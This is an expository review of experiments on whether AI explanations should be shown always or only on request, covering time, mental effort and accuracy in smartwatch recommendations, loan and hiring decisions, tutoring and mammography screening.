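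A written explanation takes longer to read than a similarity score, so showing it only on request could save more time. But people who ask for a score on one pair in eight might ask for a written explanation more often, or hardly ever.

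## A smartwatch assistant that hides explanations when it is confident

In *Less or More*, Xinru Wang and colleagues tested written explanations that were inconveniently long for a small screen. They timed people's decisions, asked about mental effort and always showed the AI's advice, so the experiment fairly closely tests the time and effort parts of the claim.

Forty-four participants each watched 40 half-minute videos that other people had recorded with head-mounted cameras while cooking, shopping or cleaning. Participants imagined that they were wearing the camera. After each video, a simulated smartwatch on the computer screen displayed an AI recommendation, such as opening a pantry organization tutorial on YouTube, and participants clicked to accept or dismiss it. GPT-4 had produced each recommendation from a list of objects and actions that image-recognition software identified in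 the video.

Each participant made ten decisions with each of four designs:

- **No explanation:** only the recommendation.
- **Always-on prose:** an explanation in ordinary sentences, which GPT-4 was told to keep within 25 words.
- **Always-on list:** four short items with icons, giving the user's presumed goal, activity, location and the object they were using.
- **Adaptive list:** the same list, which opened automatically if the AI's confidence was low and otherwise stayed behind a toggle button.

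The adaptive design was therefore partly on-demand. In each set of ten decisions, the list opened automatically on five and only on request on the other five. The whole experiment included only 220 decisions with an on-demand explanation.

### How the software estimated confidence

Wang and colleagues wanted explanations to appear when the AI was most likely to be wrong. A language model's stated confidence is a poor predictor of its errors, so they also checked whether GPT-4's answers were consistent.

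GPT-4 first answered with its randomness setting at zero and stated a confidence, *c*₀. It then answered the same prompt five more times with more randomness, stating a confidence *cᵢ* each time. Another program scored how close each new answer was in meaning to the original one, *sᵢ*. The final confidence was the average, over the five new answers, of

*sᵢ* × (*c*₀ + *cᵢ*) / 2.

Suppose GPT-4 outputs a confidence of 0.8 every time. If the new answers nearly repeat the original, with a similarity of 0.95, the final confidence is 0.76. If GPT-4 recommends a recipe one time and a playlist the next, and the average similarity is 0.5, the final confidence is 0.40.

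Three people rated how likely the recommendations for 27 of the videos were to be correct. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with the combined score, but only 0.17 with GPT-4's stated confidence, which was not significantly different from zero. The correlation with the combined score was clearly above zero, though with so few videos its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

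A rule like this could suit a bank. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI rates 80 loans with high confidence and gets 4 wrong, and rates 20 with low confidence and gets 6 wrong. The explanation panel would open for only 20 of the 100 loans, but those would include 6 of the 10 errors. In the face-matching experiment, people's own requests for similarity scores were less well targeted at the AI's errors.

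The weak point is the other four errors, because an officer has little reason to press a button beside a confident rating. Participants in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* relied more on loan predictions with high confidence and reported a lower cognitive load on those loans. A rule that opens the panel at low confidence therefore adds reading to the loans that already take the most effort.

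Opening the panel may not make officers more cautious either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were less sure of their decisions when the AI's certainty was low. Explaining the AI's answer or its uncertainty did not significantly change how sure they were.

### Shortening the explanation against hiding it

Wang and colleagues timed each decision from the end of the video to the click.

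| Design | Added time, compared with no explanation | Effort of reading (1–7), compared with prose | Acceptance, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on prose | 4.65 | – | −0.4 points |
| Always-on list | 1.93 | −0.82 | +6.8 points |
| Adaptive list | 2.75 | −0.59 | +0.9 points |

The paper's text gives no unit for the times, but they are almost certainly seconds, since 25 words take about six seconds to read in full. It also labels both 4.65 and 2.75 as the time for always-on prose. The 2.75 must belong to the adaptive list, because the paper reports that people were 1.90 faster with the adaptive list than with prose, and 4.65 − 1.90 = 2.75.

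Replacing the prose with the list saved a statistically significant 2.7 seconds per decision. People were on average 0.8 seconds slower with the adaptive list, which was hidden on half the decisions, than with the list that was always shown. Wang and colleagues report no test of this difference. The significance levels of their other comparisons imply a standard error of about 0.9 seconds, so a rough 95% interval runs from 1 second faster to 2.5 seconds slower with the adaptive list.

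The always-on list added only 1.9 seconds, so hiding it could not have saved much. Still, the toggle seems to have taken longer than the reading it replaced. If the list also added 1.9 seconds when it opened by itself, decisions with a toggle must have added about 3.6 seconds to produce the average increase of 2.75 seconds. Deciding whether to press the toggle, and then pressing it, could explain the extra time. But the estimate is very noisy, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often people pressed the toggle.

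The effort ratings follow the same pattern. After each set of ten decisions, participants rated the effort of deciding, of understanding how the AI made recommendations and of reading the explanation. Reading took significantly less effort with either version of the list than with prose. Hiding half the lists did not reduce it further. The average rating was 0.23 points higher for the adaptive list than for the always-on one, a difference small enough to be chance. The ratings for deciding and understanding did not differ significantly between designs.

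None of the three questions covered the effort of operating the toggle, which people complained about in interviews. Thirty of the 44 participants disliked the extra interaction in the adaptive design, and one said that pressing another button "just seems like an unnecessary step". Fifteen found the design quick and easy, and 28 wanted more control over how much explanation they saw. Someone can want that control in general and still be annoyed at having to use it after every video.

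These results suggest that a bank should shorten an explanation before hiding it. However, the comparison of the two lists tests only whether hiding an already short explanation helps. A loan officer's panel might hold several paragraphs, and hiding those behind a button could save much more than it did here.

The study's setting also differed from daily use. Participants clicked with a mouse, which is easier than tapping a small target on a wrist while walking. They also had nothing else to do, and one participant pointed out that someone driving would not want to stop and read. Wang and colleagues suspect that people in the laboratory were unusually curious about the explanations. People might open fewer of them in daily use, and the adaptive list might then save time after all.

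### Acceptance is not accuracy

People accepted more recommendations with the always-on list than with any other design, including 5.8 percentage points more than with the adaptive list. The researchers did not score decisions as right or wrong, so we can't tell whether the extra recommendations people accepted were good ones. Some of the extra acceptance may have been overreliance, since the AI's confidence was low for half of the recommendations.

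Wang and colleagues suggest that people with the always-on list had less time to overthink and relied on icons that made the recommendation seem trustworthy. If they are right, hiding the list may have helped. But a list that names the wrong room or object is easy to check against a video, so hiding it could leave the mistake unnoticed. Reporting acceptance separately for high and low confidence would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

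An unchanged acceptance rate is also hard to interpret, because people can change how they check advice without accepting it more or less often. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted an AI's scheduling advice. But eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about, so they could miss a problem that was visible in the plan but left out of the explanation.

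### Explanations for people who distrust the AI

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) based their display rule on how much the user trusted the AI, rather than on the AI's confidence, and they did measure accuracy. Members of the public answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses, with 20 to 30 people in each condition. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

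One group never saw explanations, a second always saw three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer, and a third saw them only when their last trust rating was 4 or lower. When trust was low and people had initially disagreed with the AI, the third group's adaptive explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31% and raised accuracy by 10–19% compared with no explanation. Always showing explanations did not produce a similar improvement, and it made the doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw every explanation saw many misleading ones and stopped believing them.

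This study is some of the better evidence that showing fewer explanations can preserve accuracy or even improve it. Its evidence is weaker on how the adaptive design compares with always-on explanations, because the significance tests compared the adaptive design only with no explanation. It also provides no evidence about speed, because anyone who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, to encourage them to read it.

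A "why?" button would be simpler and would serve an officer who distrusts a rating, but an officer who trusts the AI too much won't press it. When trust was above 8, Srinivasan and Thomason tested counter-explanations, which gave reasons why the AI might be wrong. These reduced overreliance by 10–23%. A compulsory ten-second pause without any explanation also reduced it among people with high trust, so slowing people down may be enough.

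A bank would struggle to use the rule. Participants had to report their trust after every problem, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate it accurately from behavior alone. Participants also learned immediately whether the AI had been right, while a borrower can take years to default.

### Fading the parts that don't matter

Software can also keep a whole explanation on the screen but make the less useful parts less prominent. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Selective Explanations* with an AI that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The original explanation highlighted the ten words that most influenced the AI's answer, but some of these, such as "this" and "to", don't indicate whether a reviewer liked a film.

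In the selective version, participants marked the words they considered relevant in ten sample reviews. A small statistical model learned from their choices to predict which highlighted words they would find irrelevant in new reviews, and the software turned those words gray. The gray words stayed readable, so participants did not have to decide whether to open anything.

The first experiment had 118 participants. Those who chose the words themselves reported a significantly higher workload than those who saw the original highlights, probably because choosing took effort. They judged the reviews slightly faster, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.06) and the measured time excluded the time they spent choosing words. A bank that asked its officers to customize their explanations would have to count that time. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

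Lai and colleagues ran a second experiment with 161 people, reusing the earlier participants' word choices so that nobody had to make their own. The extra workload disappeared, and time did not change (*p* = 0.76), which suggests that practice in choosing words had caused any speed-up in the first experiment. With randomly chosen reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%, and the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted fell from 44.4% to 31.5%.

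That gain is much larger than the average benefit of adding an explanation, but the study was designed so that the AI was wrong on half of the reviews. Its normal accuracy was about 85%. At that accuracy, if people over- and underrelied on the AI at the same rates, they would judge about 91% of reviews correctly with the selective highlights and 88% with the original ones. Gaining three points for no extra effort or time would still be well worthwhile, but it isn't the claimed benefit, because the selective highlights saved neither effort nor time.

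In an experiment in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people told a robot which behavior they preferred. They reported a significantly lower workload when the robot's software explained what it was uncertain about. In a related experiment, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people taught a robot by demonstration, and similar explanations made no significant difference to workload. Both tasks involved teaching a machine, so the results provide little evidence about loans, but they suggest that a request for input is easier to answer when people know what it is for.

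### When effort and time diverge

Participants who chose their own words in the film review experiment found the work harder but were, if anything, faster once it began. Effort and time also moved in different directions in other experiments with adaptive systems. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), 13 people took a test with an AI assistant that adapted its answers to their expertise. They felt slightly less rushed than with the standard assistant, but rated the test as slightly more mentally demanding and frustrating. These differences of 0.15 to 0.3 points may well be chance in such a small group, but the researchers' explanation is still plausible: novices got longer answers, with more examples, and waited longer for them.

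*GuideAI* (2026) describes a learning system that adjusts lessons to the learner's mental state. The system reduced cognitive load overall, but learners felt more time pressure during video lessons, perhaps because it kept adjusting the playback.

The time an explanation adds can also vary widely between samples. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated scenarios with and without AI-written explanations, and the explanations raised the median time per page by 6%, from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds. In a separate sample of 63 people, they raised it by 80% to 158%, depending on the scenario. The researchers had decided in advance not to treat this time as a measure of cognitive load, partly because it included the time people spent entering their ratings.

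Explanations sometimes increase both mental effort and decision time. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared different explanations of AI advice given to cybersecurity analysts. Analysts were fastest with plain-language explanations. Counterfactuals, which describe what would change the advice, took longer and had the highest workload ratings, but they also made analysts more accurate. Moving the counterfactuals behind a button would save more effort and time than hiding a four-item list, but analysts who didn't press it could lose the gain in accuracy.

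## Who asks for explanations in hiring and loan decisions

A "why?" button preserves accuracy only if people press it when the explanation would improve their decision, which isn't always when the AI is wrong. In the diagnostic experiment by Khanna and colleagues, explanations raised medical students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Students who asked for these explanations only when the advice was wrong would have been more accurate if they had never asked. Asking only about wrong advice would be ideal if the explanations exposed mistakes, as the highlighted maze routes did.

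Studies of hiring, lending and tutoring suggest that whether people ask for an explanation depends on how sure they feel, how much they enjoy thinking, and whether they might learn something they would rather not know.

### Asking when unsure

In an experiment that Cau and Spano (2025) describe in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants each judged ten job applicants from short profiles that included age, education and years of programming experience. They could request help from an AI that had been right about 78.5% of the time in testing.

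Each of four groups had a different kind of explanation available: reasons for the individual prediction, statistics about the data used to train the AI, an explanation of both the individual prediction and the model as a whole, or a hybrid of data statistics and reasons. Accuracy and overreliance did not differ significantly between the groups.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Two of the four groups had a combined 96 people, or about 48 each. With ten decisions per person, the difference between two groups that size would have had to be about eight percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected, even if all the decisions were independent.

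All four groups got help only on request, so the results compare kinds of explanation and can't show whether hiding an explanation harms accuracy. Cau and Spano describe the requests as for "AI assistance", so the button may have revealed the AI's advice as well as the explanation.

Cau and Spano later analysed who asked for help and found that these people were less confident in their decisions. They suggest that seeking support may undermine self-confidence, but it seems at least as likely that people asked because they already felt unsure, as participants in the face-matching experiment apparently did when they requested advice.

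People who scored higher on the Curiosity and Exploration Inventory-II, a questionnaire about seeking out new experiences and being comfortable with uncertainty, were more confident and asked for help less often. People who don't mind being unsure may feel less need to check.

If people ask for explanations only when they feel unsure, the explanations can help only to the extent that people feel unsure about the cases they would get wrong. Suppose a loan officer feels sure about 70 of 100 loans and gets 10 of them wrong, and feels unsure about the other 30 and gets 9 wrong. Even if the officer opens the explanation for all 30 unsure loans, it can help with only 9 of the 19 mistakes.

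### Asking because thinking is enjoyable

Need for cognition also affects who asks for explanations. In the exercise study by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, low scorers asked far less often than high scorers, but the same button also revealed the AI's recommendation. A tutoring study suggests the pattern may also hold when people request only an explanation.

In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) tested a program that teaches students an algorithm for problems in which several values must satisfy a set of rules. The program monitors how students work and gives hints, such as to use the reset button less. A button labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?" opens an explanation. The hint is already visible, so the explanation is on-demand in the strict sense.

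Of the 30 students who had the button and received at least one hint, 24 opened an explanation, and those 24 did so for an average of 75% of their hints. Including the six who never opened one, the average is 60%, far above the 12.6% of face pairs on which people requested a similarity score. But the students received an average of only 2.6 hints each, and the researchers had shown them how to use the button. An officer who sees 40 ratings a day would probably lose interest sooner.

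An eye tracker recorded how long the 24 students looked at the explanations. The average was 38.5 seconds per hint, but individual averages ranged from less than a second to 140 seconds. Students with a higher need for cognition looked at the explanations for significantly longer. These differences would not show up in a request rate alone, because a student who glances at an explanation counts the same as one who studies it for two minutes.

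Conati and colleagues also describe two studies by Millecamp and co-authors on music recommendations. In the first, users had to open the explanations themselves, and their need for cognition influenced how the explanations affected their confidence in the playlists they made. In the follow-up, the explanations were always visible, and need for cognition no longer had this influence. The studies may have differed in other ways, but the results suggest that having to open an explanation makes its benefit depend more on the user's personality.

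This would matter most if the people who seldom ask for explanations are also the ones an explanation would help. Cau and Spano (2025) found some evidence of this in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, which reanalysed data from 96 people in the hiring study and 146 in a loan study. They compared explanations of the individual prediction with summaries of how the model works, and looked at 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

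Among people with a low need for cognition, 28% copied the wrong answer with a model summary and 11% did with an explanation of the individual prediction. Among people with a high need for cognition, 17% copied it with the summary and 24% with the explanation. The explanation of the individual prediction seemed to help the people who are less likely to ask for it and mislead those who are more likely to.

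This evidence is fragile. The difference between the two groups was only just significant (*p* = 0.041). The percentages also don't match the paper's statistical model, which shows the same pattern but implies copying rates of roughly 60% to 80% for hiring decisions. Finally, Cau and Spano classified people by the explanation available to them, and people in the hiring data may not have opened it.

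In their original analysis of the loan study, Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy or cognitive load between people with high and low need for cognition. In de Jong and colleagues' experiments with partial explanations, however, people with a high need for cognition benefited more. There is fairly good evidence that need for cognition affects who opens and reads explanations, but it is much less clear who benefits from them.

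### Preferring not to know

An officer may also have a reason not to open the explanation panel. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender. They decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans between two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. A participant's decision applied to the real borrowers if the researchers randomly drew that response.

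Chan (2025) registered the design in advance in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, with a planned sample of 2,500. Chan randomly assigned half the participants to neutral pay, which did not depend on the loan's outcome, and half to pay that depended on repayment. The neutral bonus was $0.50 and the repayment bonus was $1.00, according to Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*.

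Some participants always saw an explanation of the rating and some never did, but most could choose whether to see one. Before they chose, Chan told some of them that the explanation might involve financial factors, and others that it might involve the borrowers' race and gender.

In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants given the choice looked at the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the ratings, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

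People with money at stake seem to have avoided the explanation mainly because it might show that the profitable choice was discriminatory, not because they disliked reading in general. When Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even, the gap between the two pay groups almost vanished. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial.

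Participants had reason to expect that such an explanation would make the choice harder. When the explanation showed that the AI had penalised a borrower for race or gender, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem reports this as a 40.6% relative increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%.

Other participants disapproved of choosing not to find out whether race and gender affected the rating. Chan let them pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had followed a biased recommendation, and Altiorem reports that the penalties were 51% higher for people who had made that choice.

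Chan's experiment shows that accuracy can be too narrow a test of a "why?" button. Following the AI maximised profit, but the explanation made people less likely to follow it. If accuracy means predicting who will repay, hiding the explanation behind the button could leave accuracy unchanged, or even raise it, while more borrowers lost out because of their race or gender. An experiment that measured only accuracy, time and effort could then make the button look like a success.

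Like these participants, bank staff whose pay depends on loan repayment have a reason to avoid explanations, and they probably have far more money at stake. But they may also answer to a compliance department, which gives them a reason to look at explanations. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence that incentives can suppress requests than as a guide to how many requests a bank should expect.

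### Misjudging what an explanation is worth

In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict over fairness and found that people still sometimes did not want an explanation that would help them. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan that an AI had labelled high risk. The application included a two-year gap in employment, and the available explanation was one line naming the main feature behind the label.

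Chan used an auction-like method to measure how much participants valued the explanation. Participants stated the most they would pay, and a random draw then set the price. Anyone who had offered at least that much got the explanation at the drawn price. Because the offer affects only whether someone buys, not the price, people do best by stating their true value.

Participants then received a private note saying that the borrower had spent the two years on an accredited training program. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost their job. If the gap was the main reason for the "high risk" label, the label was probably too pessimistic. If the main reason was something else, such as debt, the note mattered much less. So the note should have made the explanation more valuable.

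An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that before the note, a participant puts the chance of default at 70%, whichever feature caused the label. They will predict default with or without the explanation, so the explanation has no value to them. Now suppose that with the note, the chance of default is 20% if the gap caused the label and still 70% if something else did, and that both causes are equally likely.

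| After the note | Prediction | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Repaid (average chance of default 45%) | 55% |
| Explanation names the gap | Repaid | 80% |
| Explanation names something else | Defaulted | 70% |

After the note, the participant is right 75% of the time on average with the explanation, 20 percentage points more often than without it. This makes the explanation worth paying for, although it was worthless before the note.

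After participants read the note, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6% instead of rising, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Perhaps they felt they now understood the gap and had less to learn. When Chan first took participants through the reasoning, with a short guide covering both possible causes, the amount rose by 23.7%.

Everyone stated a price first without the note and then with it, so some of the drop might reflect fading interest. But people who had the guide followed the same order, and their offers rose. Chan (2025), in *Value of AI Explanations*, planned for 1,000 participants, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the result. A more serious concern is that the guide may have hinted at the answer Chan expected.

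Loan officers often know things about applicants that are missing from the data. An officer who has phoned an applicant about a gap in employment, like someone who has read Chan's note, has more reason than most to press the "why?" button. But Chan's results suggest that the call could make the officer less interested in the explanation.

Stating a price for an explanation is different from pressing a free button to get one, so a 25.6% fall in price might not mean a similar fall in requests. Still, the guide's success suggests an inexpensive improvement. When an officer adds a note to an application, the software could prompt the officer to consider whether the AI's reasons depend on the same fact, and offer the explanation.

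### When people explore explanations at length

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested interfaces that encouraged people to explore. These interfaces created a different problem from the shortage of requests that the results so far might suggest. In their experiment, 306 people each judged ten loan applications. They answered alone first, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. The AI was right on 70% of the applications.

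One group saw only the prediction. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation in separate tabs, including the most important features and the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the prediction. The other three groups got the same explanations through a chat assistant. The first assistant followed a script, the second also steered people toward the features they had considered important, and the third used GPT-4 to answer questions that users phrased in their own words.

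| Help with the AI's prediction | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI when it was right and they were wrong | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Steered chat | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

All four groups with explanations were significantly more likely than the first group to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong. The GPT-4 group did so most often, significantly more than the dashboard group. People with explanations also switched to correct advice more often, although only the increase in the scripted chat group was significant. The two effects largely offset each other, so final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. On average, every group was less accurate than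 the AI alone.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand something better than they do. The GPT-4 group was significantly worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying which features had influenced the AI's advice. People may have found the fluent answers to their questions satisfying without learning much from them.

The experiment had no group that always saw explanations, so it can't measure the effect of hiding them. It tests the effect of letting people explore explanations they would otherwise not have. Requests in the chat groups were also not entirely voluntary, because the software required people to view at least two kinds of explanation before finishing a conversation.

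The dashboard group took 12 minutes longer over the whole session than the group without explanations, and the GPT-4 group took 40 minutes longer. Over ten loans, that is just over a minute and four minutes extra per loan, which is enough to matter. Participants probably spent some of the extra time learning the interface and some waiting for GPT-4, which needed an average of 13 calls per loan. He and colleagues list engagement among their measures but not mental effort, so we don't know whether the extra time felt demanding.

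A bank that replaced a short fixed panel with an assistant like this could easily lose time, even if its officers used the assistant on only a few loans. If each use added four minutes, the average increase in the GPT-4 group, using the assistant on one loan in ten would add 24 seconds to the average loan. A panel that officers read for ten seconds on every loan would add less than half as much.

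People who ask for an explanation also won't necessarily judge the advice more critically. Kokje and colleagues noted that people who requested explanations in Papenkordt's study accepted wrong advice no less often. In He and colleagues' experiment, people with explanations accepted more wrong advice.

### Leaving the choice to the user

There is still a good case for letting loan officers choose whether to see an explanation. An experienced officer may understand a rating at a glance, and reading a panel that repeats what they already know would waste their time. A button also lets an officer read more about an unusual loan than a routine one, without anyone having to predict which loans will be unusual.

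The tutoring study somewhat supports this view. Six of the 30 students never opened an explanation, and Conati and colleagues asked them why. Some said the hint was already clear enough. Others hadn't wanted the hint, including one who wrote, "I prefer to just skip and continue my job." These are sensible reasons, and an explanation that was always on screen would probably have annoyed these students without helping them.

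More explanation may also be worse for some people. Students who scored high on conscientiousness (being organised and diligent) tended to learn less with explanations than without, while less conscientious students tended to learn more. Weaker readers of English found the hints more confusing when explanations came with them. These findings are tentative because the comparison involved only 41 students and left out the six who never opened an explanation. On average, students who opened explanations learned no more than those who had no access to them.

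People also want to know different things. In interviews for *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people with little technical knowledge whether an institution should adopt an AI system. The study used two systems, one that predicted job seekers' chances of employment and one that monitored the health of older people. Participants asked their own questions and a researcher answered them. Those who thought a system was risky asked why anyone wanted to use it, while those who thought it was safe were more interested in how it worked.

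But when participants in the same interviews relied on asking questions, they had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how much they had understood, even though they became more confident after hearing the answers.

People can also dismiss an explanation before seeing it. One of the six students who never opened an explanation hadn't found the hint useful and expected the explanation to be no better. That may have been right for a hint about a reset button, but it could be a mistake for a loan rating, because when advice looks useless, its reasons may be especially worth checking.

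The case for letting people choose whether to see an explanation is strongest on time and annoyance, since people usually know whether they want to read something. It is weaker on accuracy, because wanting an explanation is a poor guide to whether it would improve a decision. In these studies, requests depended on confidence, personality and pay, and in Chan's second experiment people valued an explanation less when it was more useful.

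Loan officers who have seen many AI ratings and later learned which loans defaulted may be better than the students and online participants in these studies at judging when the AI's reasons are worth reading. None of the experiments gave people that much practice, so the results may underestimate how well experienced officers would use the explanation button. But experience would not reduce the motive to avoid evidence of discrimination, and officers who never open the explanation panel would learn little about when it helps.

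A bank could leave routine reasons behind the button and always display the few facts that officers have a motive to avoid or are likely to overlook. It could also send all the explanations, opened or not, to an auditor, so that officers could no longer keep evidence of discrimination out of sight by leaving the panel closed. Auditing would not, however, help an officer catch a mistake at the time.

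## Requested support in radiology, clinics and robot supervision

Radiologists who screen mammograms (breast X-rays) have far more practice at their task than most participants in the hiring and loan experiments, so they may be better at judging when they need a computer's help. Researchers in the Netherlands tested this more than 15 years ago with software that marks possible cancers on the image.

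This software, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), normally displays its marks after the radiologist has finished looking, to catch anything they overlooked. The researchers thought CAD targeted the wrong kind of error. Radiologists often notice a tumor but judge it harmless, and many still miss tumors that the software marks. They also see so many false alarms that some have little confidence in the marks.

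### Asking about one spot at a time

Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, therefore hid the software's marks and let readers check a spot by clicking on it. If the software had marked that spot, an outline appeared with a score for how likely the spot was to be cancer. Otherwise nothing appeared. Readers could not display all the marks at once.

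The outline and score are on-demand advice more than on-demand explanations, because they don't show why the software found the spot suspicious.

Nine mammogram readers, four of them screening radiologists, each read 120 cases twice, once with clickable marks and once with no marks. Forty cases contained a cancer missed at the original screening. Readers scored each suspicious spot from 0 to 100. For each reader, Samulski and colleagues then calculated the average share of cancers found across the cut-off scores that would recall no more than 10% of the healthy women.

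| Measure | Radiologists | Other readers | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, no marks | 24.9% | 25.2% | 25.1% |
| Cancers found, marks on request | 29.3% | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Cancers found, scores combined by formula | 32.7% | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| Seconds per case, no marks | 70.0 | 97.0 | 84.7 |
| Seconds per case, marks on request | 72.8 | 96.7 | 85.9 |

Readers found significantly more cancers with the clickable marks, and reading time hardly changed. But most of the improvement came from readers who weren't radiologists. The radiologists improved by only about four percentage points, and one of the four did worse. They were also significantly slower, by 2.8 seconds per case, almost entirely because one radiologist took 13 seconds longer.

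The researchers calculated the row of combined scores afterwards, taking a weighted average of the reader's score and the software's for each spot the reader had reported without the software's help. The radiologists would have found slightly more cancers this way than they did by clicking and deciding for themselves. With only four radiologists, the difference could easily be chance, but it suggests that experts who ask for a second opinion don't always make full use of it.

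The software placed 41 marks on cancers and raised 546 false alarms. The published counts imply that readers clicked to open about 81% of the marks on cancers and 50% of the false alarms. On average, they neither opened nor reported five of the marks on cancers. Hiding the marks therefore spared readers half of the false alarms, and they missed few cancers among the marks they left unopened.

Readers also asked very often, averaging 13.6 clicks per case in an early report from the same group, *Effectiveness of an Interactive CAD System for Mammographic Mass Detection* (Karssemeijer, Samulski and colleagues, 2008). Yet reading took 104 seconds with the marks and 105 without. Clicking was probably quick because readers were already looking at the spot they asked about, and the answer concerned only that spot. A bank could similarly let an officer click on a worrying item in an application,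 such as a gap in employment, to see how much it had affected the rating. Such an on-demand explanation might need less thought than a general "why?" button.

### Requested marks against automatic ones

Both of those experiments compared requested marks with no marks, so they can't show what happens when a clinic hides marks that used to appear automatically. In *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013), nine screening radiologists and three trainees read 200 cases twice, once with marks they could request by clicking and once with automatic marks. In the automatic session, they recorded their findings before and after the marks appeared, and the first set of findings measured how well they did without help.

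The measure was similar to the earlier one but allowed readers to recall up to 20% of the women without cancer. Readers scored 0.57 without help, and the automatic marks made no difference. With clickable marks they scored 0.62, significantly better than without help (*p* = 0.009). Unusually, requested help seems to have been more useful than automatic help.

This result may not be due to the button, though, because the two kinds of marks differed in two other ways, either of which could explain it. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, the automatic marks were outlines without scores, whereas a clicked mark came with its score. The automatic marks also appeared only after readers had recorded their first findings, while the clickable ones were available from the start. A fairer test would have put scores on the automatic marks and shown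 both kinds at the same stage.

AuntMinnieEurope also reports that readers detected 67 of the 80 cancers (84%) with automatic marks and 73 (91%) with clickable ones. Averages across 12 readers would probably not be whole numbers, so these figures are more likely the numbers of cancers the software marked in each version. If so, the clickable version also had the advantage of more correct marks.

According to Health Imaging's *Asking for help*, Hupse and colleagues suggest that false alarms in unexpected places disrupted reading. More experienced readers already did well without help, so they gained less or nothing from the clickable marks, as in the earlier experiment. The average results therefore overstate the benefit for expert users.

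These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2010 experiment, the software was set to produce an average of two false alarms per healthy image, so hiding its marks removed a lot of clutter. Hiding the marks of more accurate software would remove much less. For the same reason, it would make sense to put an explanation panel behind a button if it were full of irrelevant reasons, but not if it were short and relevant.

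In later experiments, marks available throughout the reading saved time. Radiology Business' *Radiologists can reduce ABUS interpretation time by using concurrent-read CAD system* describes a study in which 18 radiologists read 185 breast ultrasound scans with and without the software. The software cut the average time from 3 minutes 33 seconds to 2 minutes 24 seconds, and accuracy passed a non-inferiority test. In a smaller study of three-dimensional mammograms, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Adding CAD to DBT can cut reading time by 14%*, four radiologists took 62 seconds per case with marks and 72 without, with practically the same accuracy.

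Neither study included marks that appeared only on request. Both show that information on the screen can save more time than it takes to read, probably because it directs people to the right place in a large set of images. Putting such marks behind a button could make radiologists slower. An explanation could likewise save a loan officer time by pointing to two missed payments in a long file, but a panel that repeats the first page would not.

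### Agreeing quickly and disagreeing slowly

Among clinicians who could always see the advice, explanations seem to have had opposite effects on speed depending on whether the clinicians followed the advice. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) studied CORONET, a tool that helps decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. It scores each patient from 0 to 3 and recommends admission for scores above 1.

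Twenty-three doctors, nurses and other health professionals decided what to do with ten invented patients. For the first five, they saw only the score and the recommendation. For the other five, they also saw two explanatory charts. One placed the patient among earlier patients whose outcomes were known, and the other showed how much each feature, such as a blood test result, had pushed the score toward admission or discharge.

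| What clinicians saw | Median time when they followed the tool | Median time when they rejected its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Score and recommendation | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score, recommendation and explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

With explanations, clinicians were ten seconds faster when they followed the tool's advice (*p* = 0.04) and 23 seconds slower when they rejected it, although the slowdown was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17). The total time they spent on the five patients did not differ significantly either.

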